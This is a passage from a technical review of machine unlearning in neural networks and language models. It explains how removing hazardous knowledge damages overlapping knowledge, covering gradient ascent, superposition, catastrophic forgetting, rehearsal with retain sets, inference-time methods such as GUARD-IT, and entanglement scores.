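$$a_f = 0.8s + 0.6u, \qquad a_j = 0.8s + 0.6v,$$

and suppose that the outgoing gradients are identical, which is the worst case. The overlap is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, so unlearning $f$ has 64 per cent as much effect on $j$.

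Removing $s$ from the update leaves $\eta\, g_f (0.6u)^\top$. The effect on $j$ falls from 0.64 to 0, because $u$ is perpendicular to everything in $a_j$. The effect on $f$ also falls, from 1 to 0.36, because nearly two thirds of the apparent forgetting came from damage to $s$, which the two facts share. A step 2.8 times as long restores the full effect on $f$ and still doesn't affect $j$, but it does more harm to any other fact that uses $u$. Several unlearning methods, including Sondej and Yang's, project out shared components in roughly this way.

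Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built the same split into a two-layer memory model in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. Each fact's input combines a direction common to all facts with one of its own. The model first learned two groups of facts, one with answers from the first half of the vocabulary and the other with answers from the second half. It then trained only on new facts with answers from the second half. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, went through the same three phases on invented biographies.

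The collapse came from the common direction. All the new facts pushed the model towards the same half of the vocabulary, so their updates combined to move every old representation together. When the team undid only the part of the weight change that acted on the common direction, recall of the first group returned almost entirely. The later erosion came from accumulated small changes to what distinguished each fact from the others. So the shared part of an update mostly suppresses old facts, and the specific parts overwrite them.

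The recovery depended on normalisation, a step in every transformer that rescales activations to a fixed size. After rescaling, a large common part leaves little room for the specific parts, which the model needs to answer the new questions correctly, so further training shrinks the common part again. Gradient ascent gives the model no new answers to learn, so the shift may never reverse unless training on the retain set reverses it.

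The collapse also requires the updates to point in similar directions. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from the whole vocabulary, the updates largely cancelled out and caused only slow erosion. A forget set about a single subject, such as virology, has answers from a narrow vocabulary, so its updates would probably align more closely.

### From one fact to a whole forget set

The update formula covers one small step on one fact. Dolgova and Stich worked out what happens after many steps in linear regression, a model that predicts a number from the dot product of its weights with an input $x$. Let $e_f$ and $e_q$ be the original errors on the deleted example and on a kept one. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies the error on the deleted example by $1 + 2\eta\|x_f\|^2$, and after $T$ steps the error on the kept example is

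$$e_q + m\,e_f, \qquad m = \frac{x_q \cdot x_f}{\|x_f\|^2}\left[(1 + 2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T - 1\right].$$

The loss is the square of this error, which is $e_q^2 + 2m\,e_q e_f + m^2 e_f^2$. For a single small step, the update formula describes the middle term, which raises the loss if the two errors have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. Dolgova and Stich assume that the errors come from random noise, so the middle term averages to almost zero over many examples. The last term remains because it is never negative, and it grows with the square of the overlap $x_q \cdot x_f$. A kept example with an overlap of 0.9 has nine times as much extra loss as one with an overlap of 0.3.

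The factor in square brackets grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step multiplies the error on the deleted example by 1.1, ten steps multiply it by 2.6 and fifty by 117. This growth is specific to squared error. With a language model's prediction loss, the size of the steps levels off.

For forget sets with many examples, Dolgova and Stich studied random labelling, which trains a yes-or-no classifier to give random answers on the forget set. The damage to a kept example depends mainly on its projection onto the span of the forget set. The span contains every sum of multiples of the forget examples, and the projection is the part of the kept example that lies inside the span.

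A kept example can have a large projection without being very close to any single forget example. For example, if two forget examples are perpendicular and have length 1, a kept example of length 1 with an overlap of 0.6 with each has a projection of length $\sqrt{0.36 + 0.36} \approx 0.85$. A developer who compared it with the forget examples one at a time would underestimate the risk.

This proof is hard to apply to language models because it assumes at least as many dimensions as examples. A forget set of virology papers contains many thousands of tokens, enough to span every direction in a typical layer. All of the model's knowledge would then lie inside the span, so predicting the damage would require knowing how strongly the forget set uses each direction.

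#### Why more training on retained data is not enough

One way to repair the damage is to keep training on the retain set. Dolgova and Stich prove that, in their idealised setting, training on all the retained data restores the predictions of a retrained model on every retained example. It doesn't restore those predictions on new inputs nearby.

An invented example shows why. A classifier has two weights, and its score is the dot product of those weights with the input. A positive score means yes and zero means undecided. The only retained example is $(1, 0)$, with a score of 2, and the forget example is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Retraining on the retained example alone gives the weights $(2, 0)$, the smallest that fit it. Random labelling pushes the forget example's score to 0, while training on the retained example keeps that example's score at 2. Only the weights $(2, -1.5)$ give both scores.

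Unlearning does not damage the retained example. But a new input at $(0.8, 0.6)$, close to the forget example, scores 1.6 with the retrained weights and only 0.7 with the unlearned ones. The retained example fixes the first weight but not the second, so unlearning can change the second. A developer who tested only on retained examples would miss this damage.

### The tests on images

Dolgova and Stich tested these predictions on image classifiers. Their experiment on forgetting the digit 9 used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Digits closer to the 9 tended to lose more accuracy under both gradient ascent and random labelling. The results were averaged over ten repeats, but the trend rests on only nine remaining digits.

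A harder test used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a 56-layer network and then had it unlearn half of the pictures of couches. A retrained network still recognises couches from the other half, so the right outcome is subtler than forgetting what a couch is. The percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs, were:

| Method | Retained images, all classes | Retained couches | New couches | Deleted couches |
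|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 68.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 70.6 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 73.2 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 53.4 |

(Influence unlearning estimates mathematically how the weights would differ without the deleted images.)

Compared with retraining, gradient ascent lost only 1.3 points on retained images as a whole, but 33 points on the retained couches. The resulting model classified 67 per cent of retained couches and 69 per cent of deleted couches correctly, so it barely distinguished the images it was supposed to keep from those it was supposed to forget. This is expected from the update formula, because two pictures of couches with the same label produce similar activations and gradients.

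One proposed explanation is that the damage spreads because unlearning trains the model towards the wrong targets on the forget set, the pictures to be deleted. The ideal target for a deleted picture is whatever a retrained model would answer, which might be "probably a couch, possibly a bed". The local teacher method approximates this answer without full retraining. It picks the 1,000 retained images whose representations are closest to the average deleted one, and trains a small eight-layer network, the teacher, on those alone. The teacher then labels the deleted pictures with probabilities, and the original network trains on those labels together with the true labels of the retained images. The whole procedure took about 4 minutes, compared with 26 for retraining.

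The local teacher came closest to retraining overall, and similar patterns appeared with five other classes and with a small vision transformer on a different data set. On new pictures of couches, however, random labels came closer. When Dolgova and Stich trained the teacher on randomly chosen images instead of nearby ones, accuracy on the retained couches was just as high (97.6 per cent), but accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20 per cent, far below the 47 per cent that retraining gave. So the choice of neighbours matters mainly for forgetting the right amount, and something else in the procedure, perhaps the continued training on retained images, protects the neighbours that were in the training data.

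The protection also weakened when they deleted 90 per cent of the couches. Accuracy on the remaining couches fell to 76 per cent with the local teacher, compared with 99 per cent with retraining and 32 per cent with gradient ascent.

To choose how many neighbours the teacher needs, the researchers took a single step of gradient ascent on a copy of the network and checked which retained images lost accuracy. The images most similar to the forget set lost the most accuracy. This check needs no retrained model, so a developer could in principle run it on a language model. But each forget set in these tests covered only one kind of thing, and a collection of virology papers is much more varied.

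### Superposition as many small overlaps

Even unrelated facts overlap slightly, because networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a pattern or concept that the network represents as a direction in its activations. Only $n$ directions can all be perpendicular to each other in $n$ dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Storing features along these nearly perpendicular directions is called superposition.

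In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a mid-sized language model, the squared overlaps of one direction with a full set of 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. The average squared overlap is therefore 1/4,096, so two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/64, or 0.016. A single update would typically pass on less than 2 per cent of its effect to an unrelated fact, even if the two facts had identical outgoing gradients.

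Removing a whole subject takes many updates. Suppose 10,000 updates have independent overlaps with an unrelated fact, each typically 1/64 in size and as likely to be positive as negative. Most of their effects cancel, and what remains grows with the square root of the number of updates. The total is typically $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 1/64$, or about 1.6 times the full effect of one update on its own target. The unrelated fact could therefore change more than it would from a single update aimed at it, though the change is as likely to help as to harm.

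The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the outgoing gradients are also random directions, each update passes on only about 1/4,096 and the total falls to 0.02. But if all 10,000 overlaps have the same sign and the outgoing gradients point the same way, nothing cancels and the total is 156. This is why a common direction like the one in Palit and colleagues' model can do much more damage than random overlap.

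Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, measured what happens to individual features when a network keeps learning. If $\phi_i$ is the vector that represents feature $i$, they calculate its share of the available space as

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}.$$

This capacity is 1 for a feature that is perpendicular to all the others, and lower when later layers cannot read the feature without noise from its neighbours. For example, three features of equal length at 120-degree angles in a plane each have a capacity of 2/3. If one of them shrinks to half its length without turning, its capacity falls to 1/3. A feature can therefore become hard to read by turning towards another or by shrinking.

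The fading case helps explain why Wasilewski and colleagues found that weak, overlapping features were most at risk. They also found that features were most fragile soon after the network first learned them and became more stable later, even when they still shared a direction with other features.

In a real network, the fading of features may matter more than their overlap. Masip and colleagues trained a vision transformer on five image tasks in turn and tracked its most important features with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that matches features between versions of a model. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell while the overlap between features stayed largely stable and the features became shorter. Accuracy could also fall because later layers no longer fit the changed features, so the team rebuilt the output layer to fit them. This restored accuracy on the first task but hardly helped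 on the others. In a second version of the experiment, overlap was higher. Both studies are small, and a crosscoder finds features only approximately.

Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, can weaken a feature even when the new training never uses it. The effect is probably small in unlearning because the runs are usually short, but no measure of similarity to the forget set would predict this collateral damage.

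### Where the formula breaks down

The update formula is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current weights. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built an unlearning method on this approximation in *How Hard Can It Be?*, and their results give some idea of how far to trust it. At each step, the method finds the update that forgets a required amount while harming performance on the retain set least. In an image classifier, the amount forgotten was almost exactly proportional to the amount required. On Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, a version designed to keep improving performance on the retain set made it slightly worse, but improved it when the step size was smaller.

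The overlaps also change as unlearning proceeds. In Chen and colleagues' image classifier, the dot product between the forget and retain gradients rose. *UNO* (2025) reports that in models that generate images or other data, the cosine between the two gradients started at about 0.8 and fell. These results need not conflict, because a dot product, unlike a cosine, depends on the gradients' lengths, and the models and methods differed. In both cases, a value measured before the first step would have been wrong later.

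The choice of optimiser can matter even more. The formula assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. AdamW's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, however small its gradient, so it can cause strong interference between two facts that rely on almost entirely different weights. Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient is $(1, 0.01)$ for the forget fact and $(0.01, 1)$ for a kept fact. A plain gradient step changes the kept fact by 2 per cent as much as the forget fact. AdamW's first step moves both weights equally, so it changes both facts by the same amount.

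The formula also leaves out the nonlinear parts of a network. A change in one layer alters the activations that all later layers receive. Normalisation can first amplify a shared shift and later reverse it, as in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

Overlap can also improve the model's performance on facts it is meant to keep. If the gradients for the forget fact and the kept fact point in opposing directions, raising the loss on the forget fact lowers it on the kept one. For example, training a reading network on "pint" made it worse at "tint", so unlearning "pint" should make it better at "tint". Some of the knowledge near a forget set may improve in the same way, and an average over all of it would then understate the damage to the facts that got worse.

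### Does the most similar knowledge suffer most?

Research on learning several tasks in sequence seems to contradict this. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found that a new task does the most damage to an old one when the two are moderately similar, and less when they are very similar or very different.

Two experiments disagreed about whether a new task does more damage when it resembles an old one. In the first, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks. Learning another pair of objects then damaged that ability less than learning a pair of animals did. In the second, a network learned two animals and two objects together, and learning more objects then damaged its recognition of the old objects more than of the animals. The proposed explanation is that the first network had no reason to represent animals and objects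 differently, so both new tasks were similar to the old one, and the slightly less similar animal task did more harm. The second network had learned to separate animals from objects, which protected its recognition of the animals.

To test this directly, they blended the pictures and labels of an old task with those of a very different new one, in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. They also analysed a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. As in the update formula, the change in its output on an old example is a sum over the new examples of each one's feature overlap with the old example multiplied by its error. If there is no overlap, the output doesn't change. If the new task is identical to the old one, the overlap is complete, but the network already gives the right answers, so the errors are small and the output barely changes.

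Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) reproduced the pattern in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, where they could control the similarity exactly. A small "student" network learned to imitate one fixed "teacher" network and then another. Forgetting was worst when the teachers' weights were partly aligned. When the weights were identical, the student forgot quickly at first and then largely recovered. Lee and colleagues suggest that very different teachers cause little forgetting because the student can use separate hidden units for each.

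They also separated similarity in features (what a network detects in its input) from similarity in readouts (how it combines those features into an answer). Peak forgetting was lowest when the features were entirely different but the readout was the same, while long-run forgetting was lowest when both were identical. The effect of similarity therefore depends on when one measures forgetting, and possibly on the network. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2013 comparison of similar and dissimilar tasks got different results with different activation functions.

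In sequential learning, very similar tasks are safe because their correct answers agree, so training on one also supports the other. Unlearning by gradient ascent instead trains the model away from the correct answers on the forget set, so it should do more harm to kept facts that more closely resemble that set. RMU should behave similarly, since it pushes all activations that resemble the forget set's towards one meaningless vector.

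Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for a single small step. For gradients of fixed length, the minimum damage to the retain set never falls as the dot product between the forget and retain gradients rises, and it is highest when the two sets are identical. In their experiments, every unlearning method they compared did worse as they made the forget and retain images more alike. Their language-model test gave a similar result, but its "similar" retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set, so part of the difficulty came from requiring the model to forget and retain the same information.

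The local teacher may be an exception because it trains the model towards plausible answers on the forget set, and these largely agree with the correct answers for neighbouring examples. Such a method might do fairly little damage to the knowledge closest to the forget set and the most damage to knowledge that is only moderately similar.

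## Does rehearsal, or a separate memory, protect the rest of what the model knows?

French concluded that a network has to give up some ability to generalise to forget less. People seem to avoid this trade-off. One explanation is the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) set out in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. In this theory, the brain has two memories that work differently. This suggests that a developer could limit the damage from unlearning by continuing to train the model on old material during the removal, or by making the change somewhere other than the main weights.

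### A fast memory and a slow one

The theory grew out of studies of amnesia. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient, HM, after surgery had removed large parts of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. HM could barely form new memories and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories and his intellect seemed intact. In some other patients, the memory loss goes back 15 years or more. Rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of an experience behaved as if it had never happened, while rats that lost it later remembered much more. A new memory therefore seems to depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually become independent of it.

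McClelland and colleagues explain this by the different roles of the hippocampus and the neocortex. The hippocampus records an experience quickly and in a sparse code, so even similar experiences share few active cells. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping codes, so what it learns about one thing carries over to similar things. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences, and each replay slightly changes the connections in the neocortex. In recordings from rats, hippocampal cells that fired together during exploration also tended to fire together during later sleep, which supports part of this account.

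The neocortex has to learn slowly for two reasons. Small changes to its connections let it average over many experiences and keep what they have in common. Also, several large changes at once can undo each other, because the best change to one connection depends on all the others.

### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small network, originally David Rumelhart's, that answered questions about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Given "robin can", for example, it had to activate "grow", "move" and "fly". After 500 passes through the facts, its representations of the two birds were much alike, and closer to those of the fish than to those of the plants. This overlap helped when the team added a sparrow. After being taught only that the sparrow was a bird, the network also answered other questions about it correctly when the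 answer was the same for the robin and the canary.

They then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. In focused learning they trained it on the penguin alone, and in interleaved learning they mixed the penguin in with all the old facts, at the same learning rate. Focused learning was much faster, but the network came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers improved slightly for fish and got much worse for birds. Interleaved learning took many more presentations of the penguin but caused hardly any interference.

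Mixing old material into new training in this way is called rehearsal. It works because each robin example corrects any damage the last penguin example did to what the network learned about robins, until the weights fit both. More recently, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reported that a network that could learn only through its weights forgot one category while it trained on the next, and did better when the examples alternated.

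### Facts that fit need less rehearsal

The original theory implied that all new knowledge enters the neocortex slowly, but a later experiment on rats contradicted this. The rats took several weeks to learn where in an arena to dig for each of six flavours of food. They then learned where to dig for two more flavours from a single exposure to each, and still remembered after losing the hippocampus two days later. They did not learn this quickly in an unfamiliar arena.

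*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) revised the theory to account for this. The penguin contradicted what the network already knew about birds. When the new item was a bird that flies, the same network learned it quickly without disturbing the old facts. Only information that conflicts with existing knowledge needs slow, interleaved training.

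A new item can lie partly along dimensions a network already has and partly along a new one. According to McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen (2020), in *Integration of new information in memory*, the network can learn the first part without rehearsal and needs rehearsal only for the second. If the new item overlaps with only one branch of what the network knows, such as birds, rehearsal can concentrate on that branch. Rajat Saxena and colleagues tested this idea in *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning* (2022). Saxena says in UC Irvine's *Solving Algorithm 'Amnesia' Reveals Clues to How We Learn* that networks learned without forgetting when they rehearsed a much smaller subset of the old material, mainly items similar to the new ones.

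A new item can closely resemble old ones and still be inconsistent with them. A penguin is much like a robin, for example, and knowledge about robins was among the most damaged. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* gives a reason: when two successive tasks are similar, networks tend to adapt the representations they already have, which speeds up learning of the second task but damages knowledge of the first.

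Unlearning is much more like learning about the penguin than learning about an ordinary bird, because making a true statement about a virus improbable conflicts with the rest of what the model knows about viruses. The updated theory therefore gives little reason to expect unlearning to be harmless, and it strongly supports rehearsing the knowledge most closely related to what is being removed.

### The retain set as rehearsal

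A retain set serves the same purpose as the old facts in the penguin experiment. McClelland and colleagues could rehearse everything their network had learned, because that was only 32 combinations of item and relation, whereas a retain set is a small sample of what a language model has learned.

The simplest prediction is that a retain set protects only what it covers. Under the theory, some protection can spread because most facts are partly regular and partly arbitrary. A retain set of ordinary virology should help to preserve what virology texts have in common, such as their vocabulary and general principles, even in texts it doesn't include. It should do much less for an arbitrary fact, such as the year someone isolated a particular virus, unless that fact is in the set. Dolgova and Stich's proof that training on retained data can leave nearby inputs exposed also suggests that protection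 outside the set is limited.

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested which neighbours need protecting. They made Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, forget ten famous people, using 150 questions and answers about them. They then measured the damage on three sets of questions that the model had answered correctly before:

- **Same profession** (150 questions). If the model is to forget J. K. Rowling, this set might ask on which river Mark Twain worked as a steamboat pilot.
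- **Linked people** (182 questions). These concern people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from the target's page, such as Emma Watson, who starred in the Harry Potter films.
- **Same form** (212 questions). If the forget set asks when Rowling was born, this set might ask when Nelson Mandela was born.

To compare the form of two questions, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the single-character edits needed to turn one question into the other. The similarity is 1 minus that count divided by the length of the longer question. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" differ by two edits in 17 characters, so their similarity is 0.88. Chang and Lee counted 0.75 or more as the same form. They kept the other two sets at 0.4 or less so that questions on a shared topic would not also share wording.

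They compared four unlearning methods without a retain set, adjusting each to forget by a similar amount. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they used "I don't know" training, which teaches the model to give that answer to the forget questions, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer a refusal to the true answer. Their score averages four measures, including the probability of the right answer and whether the model's reply is factually correct. The percentages of the original score lost were:

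| Method | Same profession | Linked people | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43 | 42 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| "I don't know" training | 74 | 72 | 77 |
| DPO | 70 | 76 | 82 |

Questions in the same form as the forget set lost the most under every method, and Chang and Lee conclude that form matters more than a shared profession or a link between people. But the gap is only 3 to 12 points, and the other neighbours lost between two fifths and three quarters of their score. Questions that shared both form and topic with the forget set lost the most of all.

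The evidence from TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, is weaker than Chang and Lee suggest. They report the same pattern on it, but their published scores show the opposite for three of the four methods. Under DPO, for example, scores fell by 42 per cent on questions of the same form and by 55 per cent on other questions about authors. Under NPO, the two losses were equal. Each set had only 34 questions, so neither result is strong evidence.

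It's also unclear that sentence form is the right name for what these questions share, because two questions with the same wording usually ask for the same kind of fact, such as a date of birth. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, the same-form set still lost 2 to 9 points more. One explanation is that the model represents "date of birth" in much the same way for everyone, and that the answers are all dates. Activations and gradients would then both overlap, which does the most damage according to the update formula.

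The two refusal methods may do harm in another way. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" when asked for Rowling's date of birth may start giving the same answer about Mandela's, much as the penguin's swimming spread to the robin, even though Mandela's date of birth is still in its weights.

Chang and Lee offer two more pieces of weak evidence that the form of a question matters. During gradient ascent on questions of one form, the gradients for other questions of that form grew faster than those for questions of different forms. But a gradient usually grows as the model's answer gets worse, so the faster growth may only be another measure of the damage. They also report that the model did worse on questions of the same form when they were about companies or fictional characters than when they were about people. But the scores for gradient ascent and NPO are identical to three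 decimal places in all four non-human categories, which suggests a copying error.

### Which retain set protects best?

Chang and Lee then used each of the three sets in turn as the retain set. With ordinary training on the retain set alongside the unlearning, their published scores give these average losses over the four methods, in per cent:

| Questions tested | No retain set | Retain: same profession | Retain: linked people | Retain: same form |
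|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same profession | 57 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Linked people | 58 | 57 | 50 | 54 |
| Same form | 66 | 62 | 61 | 47 |

The same-form retain set protected same-form questions an average of 14.7 points better than the other two sets did. A second kind of retain term, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to their original values, reduced that advantage to 7.35 points. The same-form set also protected the other neighbours about as well as most of the alternatives did.

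The simple prediction holds for only part of this table. Rehearsing questions about the same profession reduced the loss on such questions by 2 points, less than rehearsing either of the other sets did. So a retain set can fail to protect even the kind of knowledge it covers. The same-form set cut the loss on same-form questions from 51 to 31 per cent under gradient ascent, but made almost no difference under NPO.

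Small differences in how much each run forgot may account for some of these results. Chang and Lee allowed the forgetting score to vary between 0.65 and 0.75, and runs with the same-form retain set forgot slightly less on average than runs with the same-profession set. In a separate check with DPO, raising the score from 0.600 to 0.622 increased the loss on same-form questions from 58 to 70 per cent.

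Chang and Lee did not test hazardous knowledge, where the forget set is usually a collection of papers or code rather than short questions. In theory, rehearsing the closest harmless material should work best there too, but Li and colleagues found that this led the model to relearn what RMU had removed. A harmless virology text can reteach what the model was supposed to forget because it uses much of the knowledge that the hazardous texts rely on, whereas rehearsing robins in the penguin experiment did not have this effect. The retain set that best protects neighbouring knowledge may therefore also undo the most of the removal.

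### Keeping the change out of the weights

The other prediction is that a change should do less damage if it is stored outside the main weights, as the hippocampus stores a new experience without altering the neocortex. Several model editing methods store changes this way.

GRACE, from 2023, keeps a list of corrections beside one layer of the model. Each entry pairs a key, the activation vector that an edited input produces at that layer, with a replacement vector. If a later input's activations fall within a set distance of the key, GRACE substitutes the replacement. Otherwise, the model runs as before. WISE, from 2024, copies part of a feed-forward layer, edits the copy, and uses a routing rule to choose between the copy and the original for each input. Larimar, also from 2024 and modelled on the hippocampus, writes facts into a separate memory matrix in one step, without gradient training.

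These methods avoid overwriting, but they can still harm neighbouring knowledge if they apply a correction to the wrong input. GRACE applies a correction to any input within a set distance of a stored key. If the distance is small, it misses paraphrases of the edited fact, and if it is large, it also affects questions about related facts. Choosing the distance therefore involves French's trade-off between generalising and interfering.

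Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, applied the same principle to unlearning. Their method, GUARD-IT, changes the model's activations while it is answering and never changes its weights. It has a preparation stage and a stage that runs with every query:

1. A small separate network turns each forget text into a vector that reflects its topic, and an algorithm groups these vectors into clusters.
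2. For each cluster, GUARD-IT stores the language model's average activation vector at one early layer. It stores another average, $r$, for the retain set.
3. When a query arrives, the small network compares its topic with the clusters. If no cluster is similar enough, the model answers normally.
4. If some clusters match, GUARD-IT averages their stored vectors to get $p$ and removes the part that lies along $r$.
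5. It rescales the remainder to the typical length of an activation vector, subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of it from the query's activations $h$, and restores their original length.

In symbols, with $\hat v$ for the rescaled version of $v$,

$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r, \qquad h' = (h - \alpha \hat v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h - \alpha \hat v\|}.$$

Suppose $r = (1, 0)$ and both $p$ and $h$ are $(0.8, 0.6)$. Removing the part of $p$ shared with $r$ leaves $(0, 0.6)$, which rescales to $(0, 1)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the activations become $(0.8, 0.4)$, and restoring their original length gives about $(0.89, 0.45)$. This turns them about 10 degrees away from the forget topic.

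GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions of WMDP from 43.10 to 26.47 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.90 to 58.05. RMU left the two scores at 28.20 and 57.50, so GUARD-IT reduced accuracy slightly more on WMDP and slightly less on MMLU. But the MMLU average could hide a large loss in a subject close to the forget set, such as computer security.

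The results on TOFU are better evidence that the protection comes from separation. GUARD-IT kept the model's general usefulness within 0.01 of its original score (on a scale from 0 to 1) in all six combinations of Llama model and forget set. When Turani and colleagues applied a single vector to every query, the usefulness of the smallest model fell to zero. Most of the protection therefore comes from leaving unrelated queries alone, and the gate opened for only 1 per cent of these.

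Separation also helped when removal requests came one after another. Turani and colleagues split a forget set into ten parts and removed them in turn. GUARD-IT's combined score for forgetting and usefulness stayed constant, while the score ended at zero for half of the 16 combinations of weight-changing method and model size. A separate store should prevent this build-up of interference across removals.

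But the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, so Turani and colleagues recommend the method only for models whose developers keep the weights private. The stored vectors also need protection because they come from the forget set. Even on a private server, the gate can fail to open for a forget question, which then goes to the unmodified model. The gate opened for 86 per cent of the forget questions, and for 74 per cent when they were placed inside prompts designed to get round safeguards.

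### Where the comparison with the brain fails

The theory of complementary learning systems, like McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, is about adding memories. Interleaving can succeed because some set of weights fits both the facts about penguins and the facts about robins, and slow training finds it. In unlearning, there may be no set of weights that makes one true fact about viruses improbable and leaves everything that supports it intact. In that case, more rehearsal can't achieve both.

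A language model also doesn't replay its old texts on its own once training ends, so the developer has to supply them. A developer who starts from someone else's open-weight model may not have them. The original model could generate texts for rehearsal, but these would mostly contain what it produces readily and would seldom include obscure facts, which probably need rehearsal most.

HM's operation, which removed his hippocampus, is the closest thing to deletion in the theory. He lost his recent memories but kept the old ones, which no longer depended on the hippocampus. The knowledge a language model learns in pretraining resembles those old memories, because it isn't held in a separate store that a developer could remove. To make hazardous knowledge easy to delete in this way, the developer would have to confine it to a separate memory before training spread it through the main weights.

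## Does shared representation cause the damage, or only accompany it?

Unlearning tends to damage knowledge that shares representations with the forget set, but the sharing may not be the cause. Harmless knowledge close to hazardous virology is also specialised, and a model may have learned it so weakly that almost any change to the weights would disrupt it. Some of it depends on the removed content and would be lost however well the two were separated. To test whether overlap causes the damage, researchers have to vary the overlap, keep as much else as possible constant, and measure whether the damage changes.

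Different studies have varied the data, the model and the algorithm used in unlearning. The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 experiment that varied the model. It suggests that overlap is a cause of collateral damage, at least to subjects at some distance from the forget set. But no study has yet changed only the overlap.

### Changing the data

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, introduced a score for entanglement, which is representational overlap between two whole sets of data. They worked with image classifiers. Let $\phi_i$ be the original model's representation of example $i$ in the layer just before the output. Let $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ be the average representations of the retain set $R$ and the forget set $S$, and $\mu$ the average over all the training data. The entanglement score is

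$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R}\|\phi_i - \mu_R\|^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\|\phi_j - \mu_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu_S - \mu\|^2\right)}.$$

The numerator adds the variances of the two sets, and the denominator averages the squared distances from each set's centre to the centre of all the data. A higher score means more entanglement. Suppose the representations are single numbers, with retain examples at 0 and 2 and forget examples at 4 and 6. Each set has a variance of 1, the centres are 1 and 5, and the overall centre is 3, so the score is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If the forget examples move to 1 and 3, their centre is 2, the overall centre is 1.5, and the score rises to (1 + 1)/0.25 = 8.

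The score can be misleading because it uses only centres and spreads. If the retain examples are at −1 and 1 and the forget examples are at −10 and 10, both centres are zero and the score is infinite, even though no forget example is near a retain example. A forget set that covers several separate topics could have this problem to some degree.

To vary entanglement, Zhao and colleagues ranked the training images by distance from the overall centre and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking. On the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, the three forget sets had average entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They then measured the difference in accuracy between each unlearned model and a retrained model when tested on the forget set, the retain set and new images. To score the unlearning method, they subtracted each difference from 1 and multiplied the results.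 Differences of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, for example, give 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84.

Every method did worse on highly entangled forget sets than on less entangled ones. Methods that train the model on wrong labels did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a forgotten picture has a close neighbour in the retain set, teaching the model a wrong label for the forgotten picture also makes it apply that label to the neighbour.

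The three forget sets contained different pictures, so this design cannot isolate the effect of entanglement. The same study found that unlearning is also harder when the model has memorised the forget examples, meaning it gets them right only because it trained on them. Unusual pictures need more memorising, and how unusual a picture is may well be related to its distance from the centre. The combined score is also a poor measure of collateral damage by itself, because it falls both when a method harms retained images and when it forgets too little.

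#### The same facts in different texts

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) avoided the problem of different forget sets by keeping the facts constant and changing only the texts that taught them. The study used 862 facts about 100 fictitious people, such as who someone's father is. One copy of a language model learned each fact from its own short texts. Another learned from paragraphs that mixed together all the facts about a person, and a third from paragraphs that gave each fact a separate sentence. In every case, the training texts came in three differently worded versions.

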